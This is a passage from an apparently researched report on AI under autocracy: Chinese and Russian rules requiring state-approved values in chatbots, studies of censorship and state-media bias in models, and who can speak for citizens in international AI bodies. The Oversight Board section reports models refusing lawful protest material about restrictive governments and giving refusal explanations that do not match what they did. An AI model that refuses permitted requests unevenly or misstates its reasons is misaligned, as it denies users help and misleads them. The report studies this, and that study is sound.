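The controls have also loosened. In January 2026 the US government began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that the rule could allow sales of up to a million H200s, which would add about half to the computing power China had at the end of 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that three million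 H200s, three times IFP's upper estimate, would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029.

Despite the controls, Chinese companies have built models only months behind the top American ones. But the controls probably make it hard for them to take the lead, which requires many expensive experiments that nobody has tried yet. Some Chinese developers agree. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes industry leaders lowering expectations in January. Around then, Justin Lin, who led work on Qwen, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the top American companies within three to five years at 20% or less. Money is another constraint. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

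### Who can build, adapt or buy

China is the only autocracy whose companies could plausibly build the world's most capable models without another country's permission, and even they would need more chips or much more efficient methods. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have the money and energy to train large models, but the United States can stop supplying the chips. India has more engineers than either and has begun to train its own models at a modest scale.

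Russia and Singapore mainly adapt models that others built. A government with a small technical team could do the same, because the weights are free and running the models can be cheap. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Most of the 92 autocracies have no significant AI developer, so their governments can buy a finished service or pay someone to adapt an open model. People there have even less influence over the result, since the company that made the original model may never have operated in their country.

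### Does autocracy help or hinder innovation?

Economists have long expected autocracies to be bad at innovation, because new technology can threaten a ruler's power and entrepreneurs fear the state will seize what they build. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found evidence of the opposite in Chinese facial recognition. They matched records of local unrest with police purchases of the technology and the software its makers later produced.

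After unrest, local police bought more facial recognition technology, which seemed to reduce protests. Weather that usually makes protests more likely had less effect where police had already bought more of the technology. Beraja and colleagues found that companies also benefited from politically motivated contracts, which they define as police contracts in areas with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years of its first such contract, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. The extra products included commercial software, and companies became three times as likely to start exporting.

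Unrest may be more common in booming cities, where companies would have grown anyway, so the economists used the weather to predict unrest and got similar results. They also compared police contracts with those from other government offices in the same places, and the police contracts led to more new software. But they could not observe the officials' motives directly. They describe most of the products as small inventions rather than breakthroughs, and they do not claim that repression is the main source of China's success in AI.

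The same thing probably doesn't happen with language models. Police contracts give companies access to government data, which is valuable for recognising faces. But chatbots learn mostly from text, and police cameras provide little of it.

Censorship could make language models less capable by removing useful text from their training data. So far the effect looks small, because Chinese developers can train on foreign text and then restrict the model's answers in post-training. A model with a political filter can still be very good at mathematics. The shortage of chips seems to explain Chinese models' lag of a few months better than censorship does.

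Poor information is a bigger problem for rulers who want AI to predict dissent. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that citizens wear masks and use coded language, while local officials manipulate the figures their superiors use to judge them. Real threats are also rare, so even an accurate system makes many mistakes. Suppose a city of a million people has 100 protest organisers, and the police use a system that catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 organisers and about 10,000 innocent people. A stricter threshold would spare most innocent people but miss more organisers. These problems limit what rulers can do with AI, but not how capable a model their companies can build.

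Autocracy can also drive away the people who build AI. Noam Yuchtman, one of the economists behind the facial-recognition research, acknowledges this in Laursen's *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* and adds that foreign investors may stay away too. Russia, for example, lost about 100,000 IT specialists in 2022 alone, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to its digital minister.

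### What founders and engineers want

Liang has repeatedly told investors that DeepSeek aims to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match or exceed human thinking (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). He has also promised to keep publishing open models. Founders of American AI companies talk about general intelligence in similar terms. But a Chinese founder who disliked the government's goals would have good reason to keep quiet, so Liang's public statements are open to the same doubt as Mara's answers about censorship.

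People's actions are somewhat better evidence. Liang turned down outside investors for years and gave his models away, which fits an interest in research better than a hurry to make money. According to CIW's newsletter, he raised money in 2026 mainly because engineers were leaving for Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent, and he needed shares with a market price to persuade others to stay. These engineers seem to respond to pay and interesting work, as engineers do elsewhere. They can have these motives without supporting one-party rule, although some surely do support it, and many may be proud to help make China less dependent on foreign technology.

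Founders have had some freedom to choose what to build, but much less to oppose the government. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) traces this arrangement to the 1980s, when the Communist Party embraced private enterprise and science but continued to forbid independent political organising. Wan Runnan helped found China's first private computer company, which sold to government ministries, in 1984. He fled the country in 1989 after supporting the Tiananmen protesters. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, disappeared from public view for about three months after he criticised financial regulators in 2020. In Russia, the founder of what is now T-Bank said the Kremlin had forced him to sell his stake after he condemned the invasion of Ukraine.

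An engineer who disagrees with an order can resign, move abroad or quietly do the work badly, but open protest is far riskier than it would be in a democracy. A model's behaviour is therefore not evidence of what its makers believe.

### Sber's offer of "local values"

In June 2026 Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's deputy chairman, told Reuters that the company was offering countries in the Global South access to Russian models that would take "local values" into account. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* casts doubt on whether Russia will supply language models to other autocracies. It cites Alexander Isavnin, an IT expert, who says Russian models lag behind American and Chinese ones and can't even produce text in Cyrillic. His claim that they lag fits the evidence, but the claim about Cyrillic is hard to believe because the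 models appear on Russian-language leaderboards.

A government that wants a model fitted to its own values could adapt Qwen or DeepSeek instead of the weaker Russian version. Sber might still find customers who lack the engineers to do this, or who want a supplier outside the United States and China. Those customers would take a risk, because Sber has been under full American sanctions since 2022.

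Sber would also need someone to tell it what the local values are. If the customer is a government, officials will probably decide, and in an autocracy the public has no reliable way to correct them. A citizen could be using a model that Alibaba trained in Hangzhou, Yandex modified in Moscow and a third country's government then adjusted, without being able to tell which of them was responsible for an answer.

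## How governments shape the values that models express

Governments can influence a model's answers by telling its developer what it must and must not say, or by controlling the newspapers, websites and broadcasts it learns from. China and Russia have both written state-prescribed values into their rules for AI. Control of the media reaches further than these rules because it also affects American models that neither government regulates.

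### China's test for chatbots

China makes social media companies responsible for keeping out forbidden content, under the supervision of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services extended this system to AI on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), describe the main provisions:

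- Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". It prohibits content that incites people to subvert the state, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability.
- Article 17 covers services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Their providers must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC before release. By the CAC's count, 238 services completed the filing in 2024.
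- Article 21 punishes violations under existing laws, including those on cybersecurity and personal data.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, explains how to test a model against these rules. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, not compulsory. But it is meant to support the filing process, so a company that ignored it would have to satisfy the regulator in some other way.

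The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under the heading of violating core socialist values, nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of individuals, such as privacy. The last two cover inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public then works through several stages:

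1. It takes a sample from each source of training data, before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy", the company can't use the source. It may use foreign data, but has to combine them with Chinese data in a "reasonable" proportion, which the standard doesn't define.
2. It filters all the remaining data with keywords, software and manual checks.
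3. It trains its raters in the relevant laws and tests them. A second person has to approve every safety label.
4. It compiles at least 10,000 keywords for detecting forbidden content and updates them weekly. It also writes three sets of test questions and updates them monthly.
5. It tests the model and files the service with the CAC.
6. After release, it monitors what users type and suspends those who repeatedly enter forbidden content.

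In the third stage, Chinese safety raters apply a list of risks that the state has approved, whereas raters in the projects described earlier said which answers they preferred. Recruiting a more representative group of Chinese raters would therefore make little difference to the result. The sixth stage gives someone like Mara, who hides her opposition to censorship, a good reason not to ask a chatbot about censorship.

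These are the pass marks:

| What the assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions that might provoke forbidden content | 1,000 questions, from a set of at least 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions, from a set of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
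| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions, from a set of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The questions in the last row must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects. A general-purpose chatbot therefore can't pass by declining to discuss politics. It has to answer at least 19 out of 20 of these questions, which could include how China chooses its leaders, and an answer that called that process undemocratic might count as harming the national image. Together, these requirements push developers towards models that describe the political system in terms the government accepts.

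### Political rules inside a safety standard

Most of the 31 risks would look familiar in an American company's rules. Only three are plainly political: inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, endangering national security or harming the national image, and inciting separatism or undermining unity and social stability. Two more are broad enough to cover political speech, namely "false and harmful information" and anything else the law prohibits. The other three risks under the socialist-values heading are terrorism and extremism, ethnic hatred, and violence and pornography.

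A model that refuses to help a terrorist and one that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen protests may therefore be following the same part of the standard, so a high refusal rate isn't evidence of political censorship until we know what the questions were. Asking the same question about different governments helps tell the two kinds of refusal apart. A rule against inciting violence should lead to a refusal whichever government the user wants to attack, while a rule about China's image should lead to one only when the question is about China.

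A model that ignored the political rules could pass the main test but would fail the refusal test. The main test has 2,000 questions, including at least 50 on each of the three plainly political risks. With only that minimum, a model that failed all 150 political questions and no others would score about 92.5% and pass. But the 500 questions that the model should refuse must also include at least 20 on each of these risks. A model that answered those 60 and refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 88% and fail. A company could include more political questions than the minimum, and a regulator could object to a single embarrassing answer whatever the score.

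Companies write their own questions and keyword lists, and they can't be sure what the regulator will allow, so they have reason to block too much. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suspect the cause was a nearby rock inscription that praises Mao Zedong.

CSET's editors say it is unclear whether China can enforce the stricter measures, because its AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. However, Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment account of specialised CAC teams that audit how models answer politically sensitive questions. The CAC also reported that during its campaign between April and July 2025, the start-up BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their filters for political and pornographic content.

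### Russia's test of "spiritual and moral values"

Vladimir Putin signed a Russian law on large AI models on 26 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 September. As Kuteynikov and Popovets explain, it applies to general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, including some small enough to run on local hardware. It creates two official statuses, "sovereign" and "national", with largely the same requirements. To receive either status, the developer must be a Russian legal entity, and the model must generate and store its answers in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. Assessors must also find that the model conforms to Russian law and to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". In return, the developer gets state support, a role in shaping AI policy and possibly a protected market.

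A Chinese company must complete its assessment before it can legally offer a chatbot that might influence public opinion. A Russian company whose model fails the values test would apparently lose privileges but keep the right to operate. In practice the difference may be small, because Russia's main AI developers depend on state licences and contracts.

The law includes no procedure for testing a model's values. According to the newspaper Vedomosti, the Ministry of Digital Development is drafting one with the FSB, Russia's security service, and FSTEC, which handles export control and technical security. Developers would have to disclose how their model and its filters work. Accredited laboratories would then question the model and try to bypass its safeguards, and the ministry would make the final decision. Officials also plan to work with the industry to turn the values into a benchmark,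 a fixed set of scored questions.

The government had not issued the necessary decree by 9 October 2026, when Tatyana Matveeva, who heads the presidential office for information technology, told a forum that officials were still drafting the by-laws. The Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета, reported her remarks in *Разрабатываются подзаконные акты о духовных ценностях в искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The by-laws will also determine which technologies count as sovereign or national, which matters to companies that built their models on Alibaba's Qwen. Russia therefore has a law that requires models to have certain values, but no model has passed or failed a test for them.

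Writing the benchmark will be difficult because every question needs a correct answer, and the values can conflict. They come from a decree that Putin signed in November 2022, and include life, dignity, human rights and freedoms, patriotism, service to the fatherland, strong families, collectivism and the priority of the spiritual over the material. People in most countries would accept many of these. But if a young man asks whether he should refuse to fight in Ukraine, "life" might suggest one answer and "service to the fatherland" another. Whoever writes the marking scheme will have to decide which value comes first.

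### Who chose the values

Neither country's citizens chose its list. China's Communist Party set out twelve core socialist values at its 2012 congress, including democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law. Under "core socialist values", the AI standard lists eight risks that a model must not produce, and none of those four words appears among them. A developer could therefore satisfy that part of the standard without considering what "freedom" means.

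The public could comment on the rules, but not on the values. The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures in April 2023, and the final version was easier on developers. For example, the draft required answers to be true, while the final version called for steps to make them more accurate. Forty-one organisations, none of which represents users, then drafted the standard. They include universities, state laboratories, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and many of the companies the standard regulates, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei.

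In the spring of 2026, Russia's government consulted the public on an earlier bill that would have regulated AI much more widely, including the rights of individuals. Lawyers, businesses and even organisations close to the government criticised it. A narrower bill replaced it in June, and parliament passed that bill in July. The consultation shows that organised interests in Russia can still change a law, at least when it affects business, but not that anyone could have removed patriotism from the values or added freedom of the press.

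Many Chinese and Russian citizens probably support the lists' rules against pornography and discrimination, and some sincerely support the political rules too, as Tomas does. Some would say that a nation is entitled to set its own values without outside approval. But the governments didn't find out what their people wanted before writing the lists, and a citizen who disagrees has no safe way to campaign for a different list.

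### How often Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese models behave as we would expect from the rules. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on events censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They put each question to four Chinese and five American models, generally 100 times per model in separate conversations.

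When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, against 6% to 10% for the American models it was compared with. BaiChuan's rate was about 8%, within the American range.

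Regulation isn't the only possible explanation for the refusals. Chinese developers might have weaker technology or different customers, or they might train on text from which censors have already removed the relevant facts. Pan and Xu looked at two comparisons to separate these explanations:

- They picked out 30 less sensitive questions, about subjects that a censored Chinese search engine still covers. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these, which weak technology or different customers can't easily explain.
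- They also asked the questions in English. All the models refused somewhat more in Chinese, as they would if Chinese text were part of the cause. But this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.

The Chinese internet may have the least information on the sensitive questions, which could well explain some of the false answers. Missing information explains refusals less well, because a language model that lacks a fact will often make one up. Deliberate training or filtering by the companies seems the more likely cause of most refusals.

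The timing is also weak evidence that regulation caused the difference. ChatGLM, which refused least, was released before the Interim Measures took effect, but it also came out of a university, which could explain its openness just as well. Pan and Xu caution that their study can't establish regulation as the cause.

The study's models are also old. Seven of the nine date from 2023, and newer models have since replaced the 2025 ones from DeepSeek and OpenAI. The figures also don't show what people in China see on their phones, because Pan and Xu mostly used the models through APIs, and companies can add further controls to their apps. The Ernie Bot app, for example, responded to some questions by suggesting a change of subject and erasing the conversation.

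### Models built on Chinese ones

If an app or website did all the censoring, companies abroad could adapt Chinese open-weight models without the censorship, because the downloaded weights would not include the filter. The standard's definition of a generative AI service covers services offered to the public, so a developer that only publishes weights might not have to follow the standard.

The weights, however, seem to carry some of the values. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested two DeepSeek models on Google's cloud service, using computers mainly in the United States. It asked them whether a government or leader was doing a good job, deserved support or gave people good reason to protest. DeepSeek-V3 expressed 60 opinions about Chinese authorities, and all of them favored the authorities.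 Of DeepSeek-R1's opinions, 84% of those about Chinese authorities favored them, but only 2% of those about Turkey favored the Turkish authorities, so the model wasn't simply favorable to all governments.

A developer who adapts such a model may unknowingly pass on these opinions. Pan and Xu give the example of GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Qwen. Potential users of GeoGPT worried that it might censor their subject. But neither Pan and Xu nor the Board measured how much of the original model's behaviour remains after another company adapts it.

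Further post-training can change the political preferences that a model expresses. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects that China censors. A government could use the same technique to replace China's political preferences with its own. A small company that wants a customer service chatbot has little reason to check the model's answers about Xi Jinping, so it will probably leave China's preferences in place.

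### State media in the training data

American developers don't have to follow Chinese law, but their models learn from Chinese text. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how this text affects the models. They took about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted for newspapers or selected for Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then looked for long stretches of the same wording in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training language models.

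About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, which is about 41 times the number that come from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most of the wording had spread to other parts of the internet, so a developer couldn't remove it just by blocking official websites.

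Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had seen this material. They gave the models the first half of phrases typical of state media and asked them to continue. Each model completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

The team then tested how such text affects a model. They took Meta's Llama 2, which had been trained on little Chinese, and further trained copies of it on scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web pages. This let them separate the effect of the scripts from the effect of more Chinese text in general. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese to questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original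 model's almost 80% of the time. The other material had weaker effects.

One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the copy trained on 64,000 web pages both answered yes. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. Effects also appeared in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese, the script people use in democratic Taiwan.

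Commercial models show the pattern this experiment would predict. The researchers put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language, and had nine research assistants compare them without knowing which was which. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For other questions, the result was no different from chance. The figure was 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus, both larger models, when an AI model judged their answers. Questions from real users produced similar results.

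Finally, Waight and colleagues looked beyond China to 37 countries, from Turkmenistan to Norway, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its main language. For each country, they compared a model's answers in that language with its answers in English. The less free a country's press, the more the model tended to favour that country's government when answering in the local language. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little or were slightly more critical in the local language.

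This last result is a correlation, and countries with an unfree press differ from others in many ways. The measure also only compares answers between languages, so an answer in Turkmen could be more favourable to the government than the English one and still be critical. The experiment with Llama 2 shows that state media can cause such a shift, but nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles the training of a commercial model. The models in these audits were a few years old, so the team has repeated several of the tests on newer ones, with similar results. In a comparison of nine current models, DeepSeek's V4 Pro gave the most favourable answers about China in both languages.

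Waight and colleagues believe that the influence on AI has so far been unintentional. Chinese officials wrote their scripts for newspaper readers, and the study does not show that any government set out to manipulate Western chatbots. Governments could now try to influence models on purpose, and they would have some advantages. State media are usually free to read, and they repeat the same phrases, which models learn easily. Many independent newspapers charge their readers or try to stop AI companies from using their work.

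Preference falsification can also affect AI models, because they learn from what people publish. If people praise censorship online because they fear their government, the training data can include that praise but not their real opinions. A chatbot trained on such text may repeat the views that people in that country feel safe expressing, even if its developer is based abroad and has never dealt with that government.

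### Which governments models will criticise

The Oversight Board asked whether models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism. In March 2026 its researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers wrote in English from an Australian internet address, so none of these laws applied to them.

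On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. They refused requests to justify or satirise violence against the authorities at almost the same rate for both groups (92% and 94%). The refusals about violence therefore look like an ordinary safety rule, unlike those about flyers and limericks.

The models behind these averages differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of requests for critical material about restrictive places and 16% of those about permissive ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%, respectively. xAI's Grok 4 Fast wrote everything the researchers asked for. The report's text and one of its tables give different figures for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, apparently because someone mixed up the labels, so the individual figures for those companies are less reliable.

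Grok's results show that a developer can build a model that criticises both kinds of government equally. But Grok was also more willing than most of the models to write satire that endorsed violence, so building such a model may not always be wise.

The Board warns that models' explanations don't reliably describe why they refused a request. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes said it couldn't produce protest material about any political leader, but it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump after refusing all five against Xi Jinping. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, although the request came from Australia.

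The Board examined only the models' answers, so it couldn't determine what caused them or whether a government had asked a company for anything. Some of its results suggest caution more than sympathy for autocrats. When models advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. Models that gave an opinion were also more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones. A developer might reasonably want a model to warn people that a flyer could get them imprisoned. But refusing to write the flyer doesn't help protesters in Riyadh, and it denies help to someone in Brisbane who is planning a lawful protest against the Saudi government.

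Taiwan has a free press and no enforced law against criticising the president, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. The model may have learned to avoid subjects that are controversial in its training data or in the instructions its raters followed. If so, a government can make a subject harder to discuss with a model by arguing about it loudly, even where its laws don't apply.

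The 34% average also can't be compared directly with the 36% that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek, because they mostly asked for facts, whereas the Board asked for material to use against a government. Users can write their own flyer if a model won't, but they may not realise that anything is missing when it tells them Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist. None of the three research teams measured whether such answers change what users believe.

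Developers could reduce some of these differences. The Oversight Board wants them to disclose government requests and tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer. That would expose direct pressure, but it wouldn't help with values that a model has absorbed from text, because the developer may not know about them. Waight and colleagues mention that a model could also translate every question into English behind the scenes, so that people would get similar answers in every language. But a person writing in Vietnamese or Turkmen would then get a view of their own country drawn mostly from English-language writing about it.

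## Who can speak for people who cannot vote

A chatbot can learn about Turkmenistan from foreign writing or from the local press, but nobody in Turkmenistan chose either set of writers to speak for them. Anyone who wants people in autocracies to have a say over AI faces the same problem. People who can't safely vote or speak need someone to speak for them, and several groups offer to do so.

### What makes someone a representative

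Most theorists start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out her distinctions, and three of them matter most here:

- Authorisation is how a representative gets the position, for example through an election, an appointment or a lottery.
- Accountability is the power of the people represented to punish or remove a representative who ignores their wishes.
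- Resemblance, which Pitkin called descriptive representation, is how far a representative shares the background, interests and experiences of the people represented.

A representative can resemble people without being accountable to them. A juror drawn by lot may be very like her neighbours, but they can't vote her out. Pitkin cared most about whether representatives act in people's interests and respond to what they want. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge adds a weaker kind of accountability, in which representatives explain their decisions. Judges do this when they publish their reasons, and a company or a panel of experts could do it too.

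Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, objects that Pitkin writes as if everyone already knew who the represented were and what they wanted. He treats representation as a claim that someone makes to an audience about what a group is like and who is fit to speak for it. In Britain's 2005 election, for example, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the British as deeply worried about immigration, and many voters didn't accept that portrayal. People can always answer a claim with "who are you to tell me what I want?" But a claim can also silence them, since listeners who have heard from a spokesperson may feel no need to hear from anyone else.

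Saward's account allows for unelected spokespeople, but it works badly where people can't safely object to them. Suppose Mara, who praises censorship out of fear, lives in a closed autocracy. When an official claims to speak for her, her silence looks just like agreement. Tomas sincerely supports the censors, but they may have shaped his views. Thomas Fossen explains in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* that if politicians shape their voters' preferences, those preferences can't serve as an independent check on the politicians. Some theorists therefore ask whether a representative leaves people better able to act for themselves.

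### Her government

Mara's government can sign treaties and make companies in her country obey them, which no one else who might speak for her can do. But she didn't choose it in a competitive election and can't remove it. Its defenders could reply that elections aren't the only form of representation. The political theorist David Plotke argued that the West's emphasis on competitive elections during the Cold War could be ideological, because it gave people grounds to deny that Soviet-bloc governments represented anyone. And the list experiments in China suggest that much of the support for the Chinese government is sincere.

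Even sincere support is not authorisation, though, if people cannot withdraw it. The theorist Andrew Rehfeld defines a representative as whoever the relevant audience accepts as one. His definition describes diplomacy well, but it leaves out Mara's opinion, because the audience in international bodies is other governments, and they don't check whether she supports her government.

Four international efforts on AI show how this works.

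| Body or agreement | Who takes part | How decisions are made | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | 193 states in 2021 | Consensus | Principles that don't bind anyone |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts | The UN General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2 | Three-year term began in February 2026, with a report due each year |
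| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | Discussion only | First session in July 2026 |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding states | Consensus if possible, otherwise a two-thirds vote | Founding agreement and a first summit |

UNESCO's Recommendation has the widest support. A group of 24 experts wrote the first draft, governments negotiated the text, and China and Russia were among the states that adopted it. It rejects the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. So even governments that can't lose an election accepted limits that would protect their citizens from the state. But people like Mara can't enforce those limits through courts or elections.

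The UN panel tries to get around governments by appointing individuals. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to UN Secretary-General António Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The General Assembly then voted on his list of 40. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Another 72 states didn't vote.

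The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, who, it said, helped manage a leading state-owned bank. Any expert who lives in a closed autocracy faces a similar problem, because serving in "a personal capacity" offers little protection to someone whose government can end her career.

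The Global Dialogue is co-chaired by El Salvador, which V-Dem classifies as an electoral autocracy, and Estonia, which it classifies as a liberal democracy. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) points out that neither UN body can make binding rules. He thinks this leaves an opening for WAICO, whose functions include aligning its members' AI rules and technical standards.

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. They included Russia, Pakistan, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Brazil, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Magliveras also lists South Africa and Kenya, which V-Dem counts as democracies, like Brazil. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) names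 six post-Soviet members, including Belarus and Uzbekistan. No G7 or European Union member was among the founders, according to The Business Times' *Waico*.

Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and Xinhua reported that China had been the first to ratify. Most of the members named in these reports are autocracies by V-Dem's count, though the organisation also has members that are not.

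Only states can vote in WAICO. Its Council can meet when two thirds of members are present, and if they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority of those voting decides. With 38 members, 26 states could hold a meeting and 18 of them could make a decision. (Magliveras gives slightly lower figures, which fall short of two thirds.) The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so Magliveras worries that a few governments could end up running the organisation. Companies and individuals may give money if the Council approves. WAICO has a secretariat, but so far it has no body in which citizens or independent groups take part.

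WAICO has produced little that would affect chatbots' answers. At its first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and called for fair access to computing power, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Countries without AI developers stand to benefit from such access, and a government can press for it without consulting its citizens about free speech.

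At the Shanghai conference where China announced WAICO, Guterres said that all humanity must shape the technology that will shape its future, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the two remarks together, but giving every nation a seat doesn't ensure that all humanity has a say. The official who takes the seat for Mara's country may be one of the people she is afraid of.

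### A random sample of her compatriots

A random sample would resemble Mara's compatriots better than any official could. In 2005 the Communist Party secretary of Zeguo, a township in eastern China, let such a sample help to set the budget. James Fishkin, Baogang He and colleagues (2010), in *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place*, describe how this deliberative poll worked:

1. Officials drew up a list of 30 possible projects, including roads, parks and sewage works. Together they would have cost about 137 million yuan, but only about 40 million was available.
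2. The organisers drew 275 residents by lot. The residents rated the importance of each project on a questionnaire and received a briefing with arguments for and against.
3. On the day, 235 of them came. They discussed the projects in small groups, with local teachers in the chair, and put questions to experts.
4. They then filled in the questionnaire again.
5. The township government took up the 12 projects with the highest ratings, and the local People's Congress approved them.

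Sewage treatment rose in the ratings after the discussion. The party secretary said afterwards that he had gained more power by giving some up, because residents were more willing to accept the result. Later polls in Zeguo covered the township's whole budget.

In *Authoritarian Deliberation* (2011), Baogang He and Mark Warren explain why rulers might welcome such meetings. They argue that officials can let residents influence decisions through argument without giving them the power to decide. Officials learn what residents want and can share the blame for unpopular choices, but still control the agenda and whether to hold another meeting. The paper leaves open whether this would strengthen one-party rule or teach people to expect a share of power. More than twenty years after the first Zeguo poll, China is still a closed autocracy, which fits the first possibility better.

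The Zeguo residents influenced a decision, which most participants in AI consultations cannot claim. But their authority came from an official who could have ignored them. They also had little to fear from giving an honest opinion about sewage. If the subject were whether a chatbot should help someone mock the president, Mara would have to argue her case in front of neighbours and a teacher employed by the state. A private questionnaire would help only if she trusted the people who collected it.

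The 2021 Global Assembly on climate change chose its members by lottery from the whole world. Its organisers randomly picked 100 points on a map, with better odds for densely populated places. Local organisations near each point recruited a few candidates, and a second lottery chose one from each group so that the assembly would match the world's population by sex, age, education and views on climate. The 100 members came from 49 countries and met online for 68 hours. They presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference, but no government had to act on it. The method also depends on local organisations, and in a closed autocracy the only ones available are those the state tolerates.

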